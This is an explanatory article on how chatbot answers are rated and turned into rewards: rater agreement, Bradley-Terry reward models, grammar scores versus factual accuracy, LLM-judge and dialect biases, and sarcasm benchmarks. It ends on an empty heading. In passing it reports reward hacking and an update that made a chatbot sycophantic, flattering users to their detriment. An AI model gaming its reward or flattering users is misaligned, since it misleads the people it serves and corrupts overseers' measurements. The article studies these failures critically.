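# User Feedback and Failure Reports in Chatbot Evaluation, and the Limits of Grading on Grammar

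## How chatbot answers are rated and how ratings train a model

A chatbot is a language model that answers people in conversation. Its developers need to tell good answers from bad ones to choose which version of the model to release and to train the next one. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code, but not most of what people ask for, such as advice, an explanation, or a letter to a landlord. For these, developers rely on the judgments of people they pay, people who use the product, and other language models, and these judgments do not all measure the same thing.

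Suppose a user asks who the president of South Africa is, and the chatbot replies, "Great question! It's Jacob Zuma. Just ask if you'd like to know more about him!" The reply would fail a fact check, because Zuma left office in 2018. It would still get full marks on a grammar score, which rates spelling, grammar and fluency but ignores whether the content is true or suitable. The user may well press the thumbs-up too, because the reply is quick and friendly and they didn't know the answer themselves.

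*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a question about the South African president as its running example. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, incorrectly answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source. The person comparing the two answers chose GPT-4's, but the recorded choice doesn't show whether they preferred it for the correct name, the full sentences or the polite caveat.

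### Who judges, and in what form

Here, a rater is a person paid or recruited to judge chatbot answers. Crowd raters work in large numbers, usually through an online platform, with short instructions and no particular knowledge of the subject. Expert raters know the subject or have learned a long guideline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey, describes how ratings are bought from a specialist vendor. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and corner cases, and the vendor delivers judgments in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a smaller contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000.

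Users rate answers to their own questions, without having seen a guideline and only when they feel like it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. The paper argues for using hearts anyway, because raters who follow a guideline express the preferences of whoever wrote it, and real users want other things. That seems right, but users are often poorly equipped to check an answer, as with the South African president.

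The fourth source is the LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers in place of a person. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat test that uses one. The judge receives a question and two answers, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length and order. It writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Accuracy is only one of the six factors, and the verdict alone doesn't show how much accuracy counted.

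The form of a judgment matters about as much as its source. A rater can give one answer a score, say from 1 to 5. On the sample scale in Lambert's book, the lowest score is for an answer that is "incorrect or unhelpful", so it doesn't show which of the two faults the answer had. A rater can also choose between two answers, which people find much easier than writing an ideal answer. Raters often mark how strong the preference is as well, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Most developers then discard the strength and record only which answer was preferred. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2, but stopped with Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A button press, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, rates a single answer without comparing it to another or giving a reason. A rubric is a list of separately scored criteria, usually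 weighted.

### Whether two raters agree

Before relying on any of this, a developer wants to know whether a second rater would have given the same judgment. The percentage of cases in which two raters agree is a poor guide, because raters who call nearly everything fine will agree most of the time by accident. Suppose two raters mark the same 100 answers as accurate or inaccurate:

| | Rater 2: accurate | Rater 2: inaccurate | Total |
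|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: accurate | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater 1: inaccurate | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100. Yet each of them says "accurate" 90% of the time, so two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement, expresses how much of the remaining room the raters covered:

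kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. It is middling because, as the table shows, both raters objected to only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them objected to. If the two had agreed on 90 answers with the labels split evenly (45 and 45), chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

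A high kappa doesn't show that raters are right, because two raters who both believe a confident wrong answer agree perfectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people labeling preference data may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. A low kappa doesn't prove careless work either. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways raters differ, and only some of those differences are faults. If two people disagree about whether a joke suits a condolence letter, averaging their ratings doesn't recover a correct answer that one of them missed.

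### From choices to a reward model

Raters can compare thousands of pairs of answers, but training a chatbot requires far more judgments, on answers that nobody has seen yet. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the raters. Given a question and an answer, it outputs one number, the reward, which predicts how highly people will rate the answer. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that produces the reward.

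The raters never supplied such a number. They only picked winners, and the link between picks and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts that A wins 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is about 88%.

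Training reverses this, using raters' choices to adjust the rewards. For each pair, the reward model computes the probability of the rater's choice, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model currently gives A a reward 1 higher than B's. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31; if the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and the training step shrinks the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training over the whole set of pairs as logistic regression on differences in reward. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Raters can also rank several answers at once. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers yield 36 pairs.

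The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Since raters compare answers to the same question, a medical answer and a poem that both get a 3 are not necessarily equally good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may also be wrong, because it only had to beat the alternative shown, and in some pairs both answers are incorrect.

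This approach assumes that one number per answer can sum up everyone's preferences. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which multiplies the reward gap between two answers by a reliability figure for each rater. With a gap of 1, a reliability of 0.5 lowers the predicted chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer from 73% to 62%. This adjustment handles noisy raters but does much less for raters who consistently want something else. The survey leaves open whether a reward model should reflect the preferences of the average person, a subgroup or each individual.

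A heart or a thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the method for training on pairs doesn't apply directly. Han and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart, using a million examples in which they had raised the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10%. They counted every answer without a heart as a negative, although most users who press nothing have presumably not judged the answer. To test the effect of lacking pairs, they took a public set of paired choices, discarded one answer from each pair and trained on the rest. Accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 3% compared with the standard method. However, the heart-based model appeared to be poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

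The Bradley-Terry curve also turns up, in other units, when people rank whole chatbots. Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players, and developers have borrowed it for models that "play" each other through people's votes. In the Elo version,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

where RA and RB are the ratings of the two models. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate, so the higher-rated chatbot still loses more than one comparison in three. One unit of reward in the earlier formula corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, made ratings on this scale familiar.

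### Raising the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning changes a chatbot. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the trained model responds.

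Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only an imitation of the raters and is least reliable on text unlike anything they judged. Lambert lists what over-trained models have produced: repeated text, sudden switches of language, readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point, which is usually a copy of the model from just before this stage. The quantity to maximise becomes

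average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text, and τ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. In the exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability for that answer times exp(reward / τ).

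A small τ can make a model strongly favor an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. If 60% of raters prefer a warm answer and 40% a terse one, Bradley-Terry gives the warm answer a reward 0.41 higher. If the starting model wrote both answers equally often, the trained model writes the warm one 60% of the time when τ is 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time when τ is 0.1. With the smaller τ, the model rarely writes the answer that 40% of raters preferred, even though no rater made a mistake.

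Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of compared answers. This method uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions.

### Evaluating a model and training one

A developer can use the same judgment to evaluate a model or to train it. In evaluation, judgments help someone decide whether to release the model, or which of two versions is better, without changing the model. Training changes the model so that its answers are judged better.

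Meta used predicted hearts both to compare versions of its chatbot and as a reward in training. Han and colleagues first ran their heart-predicting model over ten versions' answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried those versions, which strongly supports using it to compare them. But the team had not directly optimised any of the ten for hearts. Once the score became a reward, the chatbot could raise it in ways not seen in those versions, where the correlation might not hold. Raising a training score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

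OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts in its A/B tests, which give a small share of users a new version and compare the results with the old one. In April 2025 it released an update that also used thumbs data as a reward in training. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users to their detriment. When a team trains a model on thumbs data, thumbs counts are no longer an independent check on the result. Expert testing and fact checks are then worth more than a larger sample of thumbs ratings.

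### What "engagement" refers to

Developers often justify using user reactions by citing their link to engagement, which can mean at least three things. The first is enjoyment, or how much a person liked the conversation, which researchers measure by asking. The second is reactions, the hearts and thumbs that people leave on particular answers. The third is return visits, or whether someone comes back days later.

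Han and colleagues measured how users' feedback on their first day with a chatbot relates to whether they return. They counted users as returning if they were active between days 8 and 14 after first trying the chatbot, and controlled for, among other things, how many prompts each user sent on the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio went with 8% higher odds of returning. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning, so for someone with an even chance, 8% higher odds means a 52% chance instead of 50%. These correlations are small and may not be causal, since people who already like a product may press hearts and come back for the same reason.

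A positive reaction also doesn't always mean that the user will continue the conversation, since Meta's users often left a heart on a friendly goodbye. Return visits are probably closer to what a company wants, but unlike a heart, they aren't tied to a particular message, and Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals are much harder to model.

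## What a grammar score measures and what it misses

Most of the judgments described so far mix several qualities of an answer, whereas a grammar score covers only the writing. A person or an LLM judge can produce a grammar score by counting mistakes, rating an answer on a scale, or picking the better written of two answers. In *REPA* (2025), a Russian benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), LLM judges compare two answers on one type of error at a time, such as fluency. The judge can also call both answers good or both bad, and a single error of that type makes an answer bad.

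Software can also score fluency without asking for an opinion, by measuring how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the usual summary is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per word)

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Broken grammar raises perplexity because it puts words where the model gives them a low probability, but a false statement may not raise it at all. "Jacob Zuma is the president of South Africa" was true for almost nine years, and plenty of text from that time repeats it, so the sentence would probably have quite a low perplexity.

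*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, asks its contributors for errors that an official authority on the language would confirm without hesitation. They must leave out matters of style, anything debatable and any rule that changed in the last 12 to 18 months, and they may use the same specific error in no more than two sentences. Rules like these make the answer key dependable, but they exclude most of the questions about writing that people disagree on.

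The bigger problem is that good chatbots rarely make indisputable errors in widely written languages. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee thought their style and language were exceptionally good, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

A grammar score also becomes less useful for comparing chatbots once nearly all their answers are free of grammar mistakes. Suppose one chatbot writes 99% of its answers without a mistake and another writes 99.5%. In a test of 200 answers each, raters should find about two answers with mistakes from the first and one from the second, and chance could easily reverse that order. A developer would need roughly 4,700 answers from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5%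 significance level, and still wouldn't know which chatbot gets more facts right.

### An experiment with planted errors

A grammar score is harmless if everyone remembers what it leaves out. It is more worrying if judges who are supposed to rate the whole answer are swayed mainly by grammar. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested this by creating answers with different flaws and asking people and language models to choose between them.

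They took 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each. Six versions were about 100 words long: a correct one, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor factual errors, one with about three major ones, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammatical mistakes. The other six repeated these types at about 50 words. The researchers read every answer and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the intended mistakes.

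The major-error answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented blend of flute playing and yoga. The ungrammatical answer sensibly tells the reader to "get with plenty sleep, and eat healthy foods also".

Twelve versions make 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for 40 questions gives 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji hired 377 crowd raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and made them wait at least 20 seconds before answering. Twenty expert raters judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The study counted as experts people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so the qualification concerned English more than the subject of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, served as LLM judges.

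Each version then received an Elo rating. All versions start at 1000, and after each comparison

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between equally rated versions the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Because the order of the games affects the final ratings, Wu and Aji ran the calculation over 10,000 random orderings.

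| Answer type | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, but half the length | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

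GPT-4 gave answers with several major factual errors a higher Elo rating than correct answers with grammatical errors, 861 to 771. A gap of that size means picking the false answer about 63% of the time. Claude-1 also favored the false answers. The experts preferred the correct ones, 1108 to 892, which corresponds to choosing them 78% of the time. The crowd raters scored the two almost equally, with 1025 for the answers with factual errors and 1015 for those with grammatical errors.

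GPT-4 penalized factual errors heavily, scoring answers with major ones 621 points below correct answers, but it scored answers with bad grammar even lower. Its instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and did not mention grammar.

The meaning of the exact order is less clear, because it depends on how many errors the answers contained and how serious they were. The prompt for the ungrammatical answers asked for five or more major language errors, while the false answers had about three factual ones. Two or three spelling mistakes lowered an answer's score far less (1213). There is no agreed way to weigh clumsy sentences against dangerous advice, and milder grammatical errors might well have reversed GPT-4's ranking. The experts' result is also less reliable than it looks. In the 50-word versions, their preference for the correct but ungrammatical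 answer shrank to 855 against 832, and each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so a gap that small means very little.

Length also affected GPT-4's ratings. It rated a full-length answer with several minor factual errors (1206) above a short one with none (1096), while the experts rated the two about equally.

Crowd judges and GPT-4 both agreed poorly with experts, with kappas of 0.08 and 0.09. GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed reasonably well with each other, with a kappa of 0.51. A developer who used Claude-1 to check GPT-4 might therefore have felt reassured, although neither model agreed much with the experts.

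The crowd's flat ratings probably reflect people not checking the facts, a problem that also appears in newer research. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd raters to mark unsupported claims in short, fluent hotel summaries written by a language model. One attention check was a summary that described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the raters passed the checks, even though they were offered a bonus. Specialists at the company reviewed a sample of the passages that raters had marked and found no error in slightly over half.

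### Separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji's remedy was to stop asking for a single verdict. Translation researchers had long scored fluency apart from adequacy, meaning whether the translation keeps the sense of the original. In the same spirit, the new system asks which answer is better in accuracy, which in helpfulness and which in language, and computes an Elo rating for each. Accuracy covers facts and logic. Helpfulness covers relevance and depth. Language covers clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone. GPT-4 answered each question in a separate query, with these results:

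| Answer type | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1200 | 1384 | 1415 |
| Correct, but half the length | 1158 | 1009 | 1199 |
| Several major factual errors | 794 | 926 | 995 |
| Spelling errors | 1139 | 1196 | 1051 |
| Grammatical errors | 1018 | 908 | 560 |

On accuracy, the ungrammatical answers now beat the false ones by 224 points, close to the experts' overall margin. The short correct answers also did better. Asking for each judgment separately seems to matter. When GPT-4 gave all three judgments in one reply, it rated long answers with one minor error as more accurate than short answers with none (1221 to 1146). Asked about accuracy alone, it correctly rated the short answers higher (1158 to 1120).

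The crowd raters hardly improved. For accuracy, they gave short correct answers a score of 963 and short answers full of major errors 955. When asked only about language, they still rated clean answers just 45 points above ungrammatical ones, which is equivalent to choosing the clean answer 56% of the time. GPT-4 had often detected the factual errors but given them too little weight, and a separate question about accuracy removes the need to weigh them against other qualities. It doesn't help a rater who never noticed the errors.

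The experts had trouble with language errors as well. Wu and Aji connect this with *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), in which Clark and colleagues argued that human evaluation was no longer a gold standard because judges couldn't tell machine-written text from human-written text. If raters can't distinguish polished prose from slightly broken prose, their grammar scores are mostly noise.

GPT-4's separate language rating isn't a pure measure of grammar either. It falls from 1415 for correct answers to 995 for answers with major factual errors, although GPT-4 wrote both without deliberate language mistakes. Even answers with actual spelling errors rated higher than 995. The rating's definition includes clarity and coherence, which "Floga" arguably lacks, but 420 points is a lot to attribute to that. GPT-4's assessment of the content seems to have affected its language rating. A narrower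 definition, closer to the one in *M-GATE*, would leave less room for this.

### Newer judges and false content

GPT-4 and Claude-1 are long out of date, but *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a newer judge, GPT-4o-mini, shares their habit. The researchers changed one important fact in each of a chatbot's answers, for example by saying that something always true is never true, and the chatbot's score fell by 13%. When they instead rewrote the answers in an irritating, sarcastic tone and left the facts alone, the score fell by 96%. They also asked judges for an overall preference and separate ones for style, correctness and three other qualities. Across chatbots, style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness. But the judge gave all these scores together, which had blurred GPT-4's ratings in the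 earlier experiment, so we can't tell from the correlation which judgment came first.

More recent judges react to false content much more strongly. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, took 50 good answers and had a model add a particular flaw to each, such as a factual error or padding. The judges scored every version from 1 to 10:

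| Judge | Original answers | With a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 4.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.20 | 3.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96 | 3.22 |

Padding the answers lowered GPT-4o's scores by only a few tenths of a point. The prompt emphasised correctness, which presumably helped. When building the set, Gao and colleagues kept a flawed answer only if GPT-4o had scored it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with the same model's later average of 4.00. The direction of the effect is probably reliable, but its exact size may not be.

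Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted fault: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. Most judges picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time under most conditions. These conditions included a strict test of style that credited a judge only if it chose correctly both before and after a rewrite into formal prose.

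Omissions were the hardest errors to catch. On a harder set of 245 items, each misjudged by at least one of the seven judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 89.7% of cases overall but in only 59.2% of those with a missing qualification. An answer about a medicine reads just as smoothly without "unless you are pregnant" as with it. A grammar score can't detect the omission, and even quite good judges apparently often miss it.

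Neither study made a judge choose between a fluent answer with factual errors and an accurate one with grammatical mistakes, so they don't settle whether Wu and Aji's ordering still holds. It seems unlikely to hold in the same form. With GPT-5.1, a factual error lowered the score by nearly six points out of ten, and grammatical mistakes would have to lower it by more than that to reproduce the old result. A judge with a vaguer prompt could still do worse.

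### Typing errors, second languages and dialect

A judge can be good at spotting false content and still mark people down for how they write. Automated essay graders have a poor record of separating the two. Walsh and Ivan (2026) recall in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that researchers could raise the scores of early systems by repeating whole paragraphs or adding phrases such as "on the other hand". A later grader used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Pasting a second copy of an answer after the first raised the scores it gave by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6.

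Walsh and Ivan, who work for the testing company Acuity Insights, tried similar tricks on the company's LLM-based grader. It scores short answers about how a student would handle a situation, such as two friends falling out over a group project, and the company designed it to ignore spelling and grammar. Duplicating the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5. Random typing errors had little effect until the text was nearly illegible. The average was still 2.98 with 30% of characters altered, but fell to 1.70 with half altered.

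This was a company testing its own product, and a steady average can hide individual scores that rose and fell. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) compared an LLM grader's marks with reference marks for each answer, and found that typos and scanning errors measurably reduced its accuracy. Replacing words with synonyms reduced it more, in some cases because the synonym changed the meaning, which a grader should detect. A developer can evidently build a judge that tolerates typing errors, but shouldn't assume that every LLM judge will.

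The mistakes of second-language writers follow patterns, unlike random typos, and judges draw conclusions about the writer from them. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, used emails by learners of Japanese, such as requests for a deadline extension, and versions that native writers had rewritten with the same content. About 1,500 Japanese raters and six LLM judges rated the emails' writers on five-point scales. The human raters scored learners 1.11 points lower than native writers for fluency and 0.57 lower for status, an average of "intelligent", "competent" and "educated". GPT-5.4's gaps were 0.95 and 0.62, respectively. All six models also rated learners lower for warmth, though by less than the human raters did.

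The lower fluency ratings may well be fair, but the lower intelligence ratings are much harder to defend when the content is the same. The models' written explanations mentioned competence in at most 11% of cases, so someone reading them to check for bias would probably have missed it. Because the study is about people's emails, it identifies a risk for chatbot evaluation but doesn't measure that risk.

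African American Language has its own grammatical features, and a grammar score based on mainstream English counts many of them as mistakes. *M-GATE* tells contributors to stick to standard rules that hold across regional variants. This avoids unfair deductions, but it also means the benchmark can't measure how well a model handles those variants.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for such a bias in *Rejected Dialects*. They used rules to convert a standard set of questions and paired answers into African American Language, then checked how often each model still scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" After the conversion to "What my partner iPhone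 PIN?", it gave the higher score to the answer that gave out the number.

When Mire and colleagues compared the same text in mainstream English and African American Language, all 17 reward models gave the mainstream version higher rewards. However, the text had been converted by rule, and speakers of the dialect had rated other texts converted with some of these rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may partly have been reacting to odd-sounding text. With pairs written by people, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American Language and two showed no clear preference, but that test was also flawed because the models scored each text without any question before it. If the bias is real, it matters more in a reward model than in a one-off evaluation, because training would push the chatbot toward mainstream English even with users who write differently.

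### Where a grammar score still helps

A grammar score is most informative where models still write badly. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams in English and German, found that smaller models' weak German often made their answers incoherent. Nobody can judge the legal reasoning in an incoherent answer, so a low language score shows that the language needs fixing first. Grammar scores are presumably even more informative in the many languages where models have seen far less text than in German.

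LLM judges are also least dependable in those languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' verdicts on the same content changed with the language, and that they did particularly badly in languages with little training text. Accuracy can drop even in a major language: in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini's fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese. Even the two most consistent of the four judges in that study changed about one verdict in nine when the language changed.

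Studies disagree about which language judges favour when two answers are in different languages. Most judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) favoured English, and low perplexity explained only part of the preference. The four judges in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* chose the Chinese version more often when they didn't call a tie. A developer therefore needs native speakers to grade the grammar, or at least to check the judge's score, for a language that models write poorly.

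The score is also an easy way to detect some problems during training. Models trained too hard on a reward can start repeating themselves or switching languages mid-answer, and a grammar check on a few hundred answers after each training run would catch much of this. Perplexity alone is a bad choice for this check because repeated text is very easy to predict and so looks fluent.

In these uses, grammar works better as a pass-fail requirement than as points toward a total. If a developer averages grammar with accuracy, good prose can offset a false answer's errors. This is roughly why GPT-4 ranked the answer about ten cups of coffee above the badly worded advice to get some sleep.

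## Rating tone, nuance and sarcasm

An answer can be accurate and well written and still misread what the user meant. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "They've just cancelled my flight for the third time. I love this airline." The chatbot replies, "That's wonderful to hear! Its frequent-flyer program is free to join, and you'll earn points on every flight." The reply is grammatical, and its claims about the program are accurate. But the user was being sarcastic and presumably wanted help getting home, or at least some sympathy. The reply misses the pragmatic meaning, which is what a speaker intends in context and can differ from the literal words.

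A rater in a hurry could also miss the user's sarcasm. To mark the reply down, they have to notice the sarcasm, work out roughly how the user feels, and decide what sort of reply would suit that mood. Raters can disagree at any of these steps. For instance, two raters may both notice the sarcasm but differ on whether a joke would cheer the user up or annoy them further.

### How often raters agree

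In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters agree on remarks like this one. They wrote 300 scenarios, each with a few sentences of background, a speaker, a listener and a remark that may hide or contradict what the speaker feels. Sixty of the remarks are sarcastic, and the rest involve passive aggression, strategic politeness, mixed signals or a change of subject to avoid an awkward topic. For each scenario, three raters independently chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation.

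In one scenario, a programmer accidentally deletes most of the team's work for the day, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three raters chose sadness. In another, someone has to cook again because their sibling is going out just before dinner, but says it's fine and not to worry about them. One rater chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy.

All three raters agreed on only 14% of scenarios. Exactly two agreed on 54%, and all three gave different answers on 31%. A version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.21 overall. It was highest for sarcasm, at 0.25, and lowest for changes of subject, at 0.06, which is hard to distinguish from chance agreement.

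Chun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real ambiguity in the remarks. That's plausible but hard to confirm, because the raters were 15 undergraduates at one American college who did the work as a graded assignment, without a practice round, at about a minute per scenario. Disagreements over fine shades of feeling should mostly be between neighboring emotions on the study's wheel of emotions, but only 31.4% were, barely above the 28.6% expected by chance. Better evidence comes from the 94 scenarios with three different answers. In 38 of them, the raters still agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, and 34 of those were unpleasant.

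That much agreement may be enough for judging a chatbot. "That's wonderful to hear!" is the wrong reply whether the stranded traveler is angry, disgusted or sad. Raters would probably agree more about which of two replies is better than about which of eight words describes the user's mood.

### How models did on the same scenarios

The team also gave the scenarios to seven models:

| Model | All scenarios | Sarcastic scenarios |
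|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.0% | 15.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 13.3% |

The best model matched the final label 25% of the time and the average was 20%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them worked examples, didn't noticeably raise the average.

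Chun and colleagues compare the 25% with "54% human majority agreement". The 54% is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of three raters chose the same emotion, giving the scenario a majority label, so it isn't a human accuracy score.

Individual raters matched the final label 61% of the time, but their own ratings helped set that label. When two or all three raters agreed, their choice became the label, so they matched it by definition. When all three disagreed, an adjudicator chose the label, nearly always from their three answers, which gave one rater a match. That makes 43 × 3 + 163 × 2 + 94 × 1 = 549 matches in 900 ratings, or 61%, so the figure is another measure of how often raters agreed with each other.

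A fairer comparison is how often one rater matched another, which the agreement counts imply was 292 out of 900 pairs, or 32%. The best model's 25% is still lower, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 25% and 54%. This comparison is not exact either, because a label that combines several people's judgments should be easier to match than one person's answer.

The models still did badly. Surprise was the final label in 23% of scenarios, so a program that always answered "surprise" would have beaten six of the seven models. Either the models read the scenarios poorly or the labels reflect habits of these particular raters, and the study can't show which. Formatting also lowered some scores, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unreadable answers 37% of the time, and scoring only its readable ones would raise its accuracy from 13% to about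 21%.

Sarcasm had the lowest average, 15%, although the raters agreed on it most. But the task was to name an emotion, and a model can recognize sarcasm and still pick the wrong emotion. In ten cases a model answered "sarcasm", which wasn't on the list, and the scoring rules converted it to "disgust". So the 15% doesn't measure how often a chatbot would congratulate the stranded traveler.

No CEI results for newer models appear to be public, and several of the seven models tested were small or fast versions even at the time. Older models did much better on a different kind of test. Gandhi (2024) compared GPT-4, Claude-3.5 and Gemini-1.5 with 567 people on 1,280 scenarios that varied a person's view of a situation, its outcome and the person's expression. The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and sometimes better. Judging emotion from a described situation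 may be easier than judging it from a remark that disguises the feeling.

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) had raters judge sarcasm directly in 690 lines of television dialogue. Four trained raters marked each line as not sarcastic or as one of seven types of sarcasm. If at least three agreed, their label stood, and the raters discussed the remaining lines. A fifth rater then labeled every line independently and agreed with the final labels at a kappa of 0.67. This is much higher than CEI's 0.21, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the *Sarc7* figure compares one person's answers with a group decision. The lines that weren't sarcastic also raised the kappa a great deal, since the fifth rater agreed on 95% of them.

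Agreement varied widely by type. The fifth rater matched the label for 87% of self-deprecating lines but only 39% of "brooding" ones, in which the speaker hides frustration behind politeness, as in "Sure, I'd love to stay late again." Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of five models, labeled 57% of all lines correctly with step-by-step reasoning but only 6% of the brooding ones.

When Gao and colleagues prompted Claude to look harder for sarcasm by comparing the emotion of the situation with that of the remark, it recognized 50% of deadpan sarcasm, up from 33%. But it correctly identified only 66% of ordinary lines, down from 91%. A chatbot prompted this way would regularly mistake sincere remarks for sarcasm.

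### What the writer meant and what readers see

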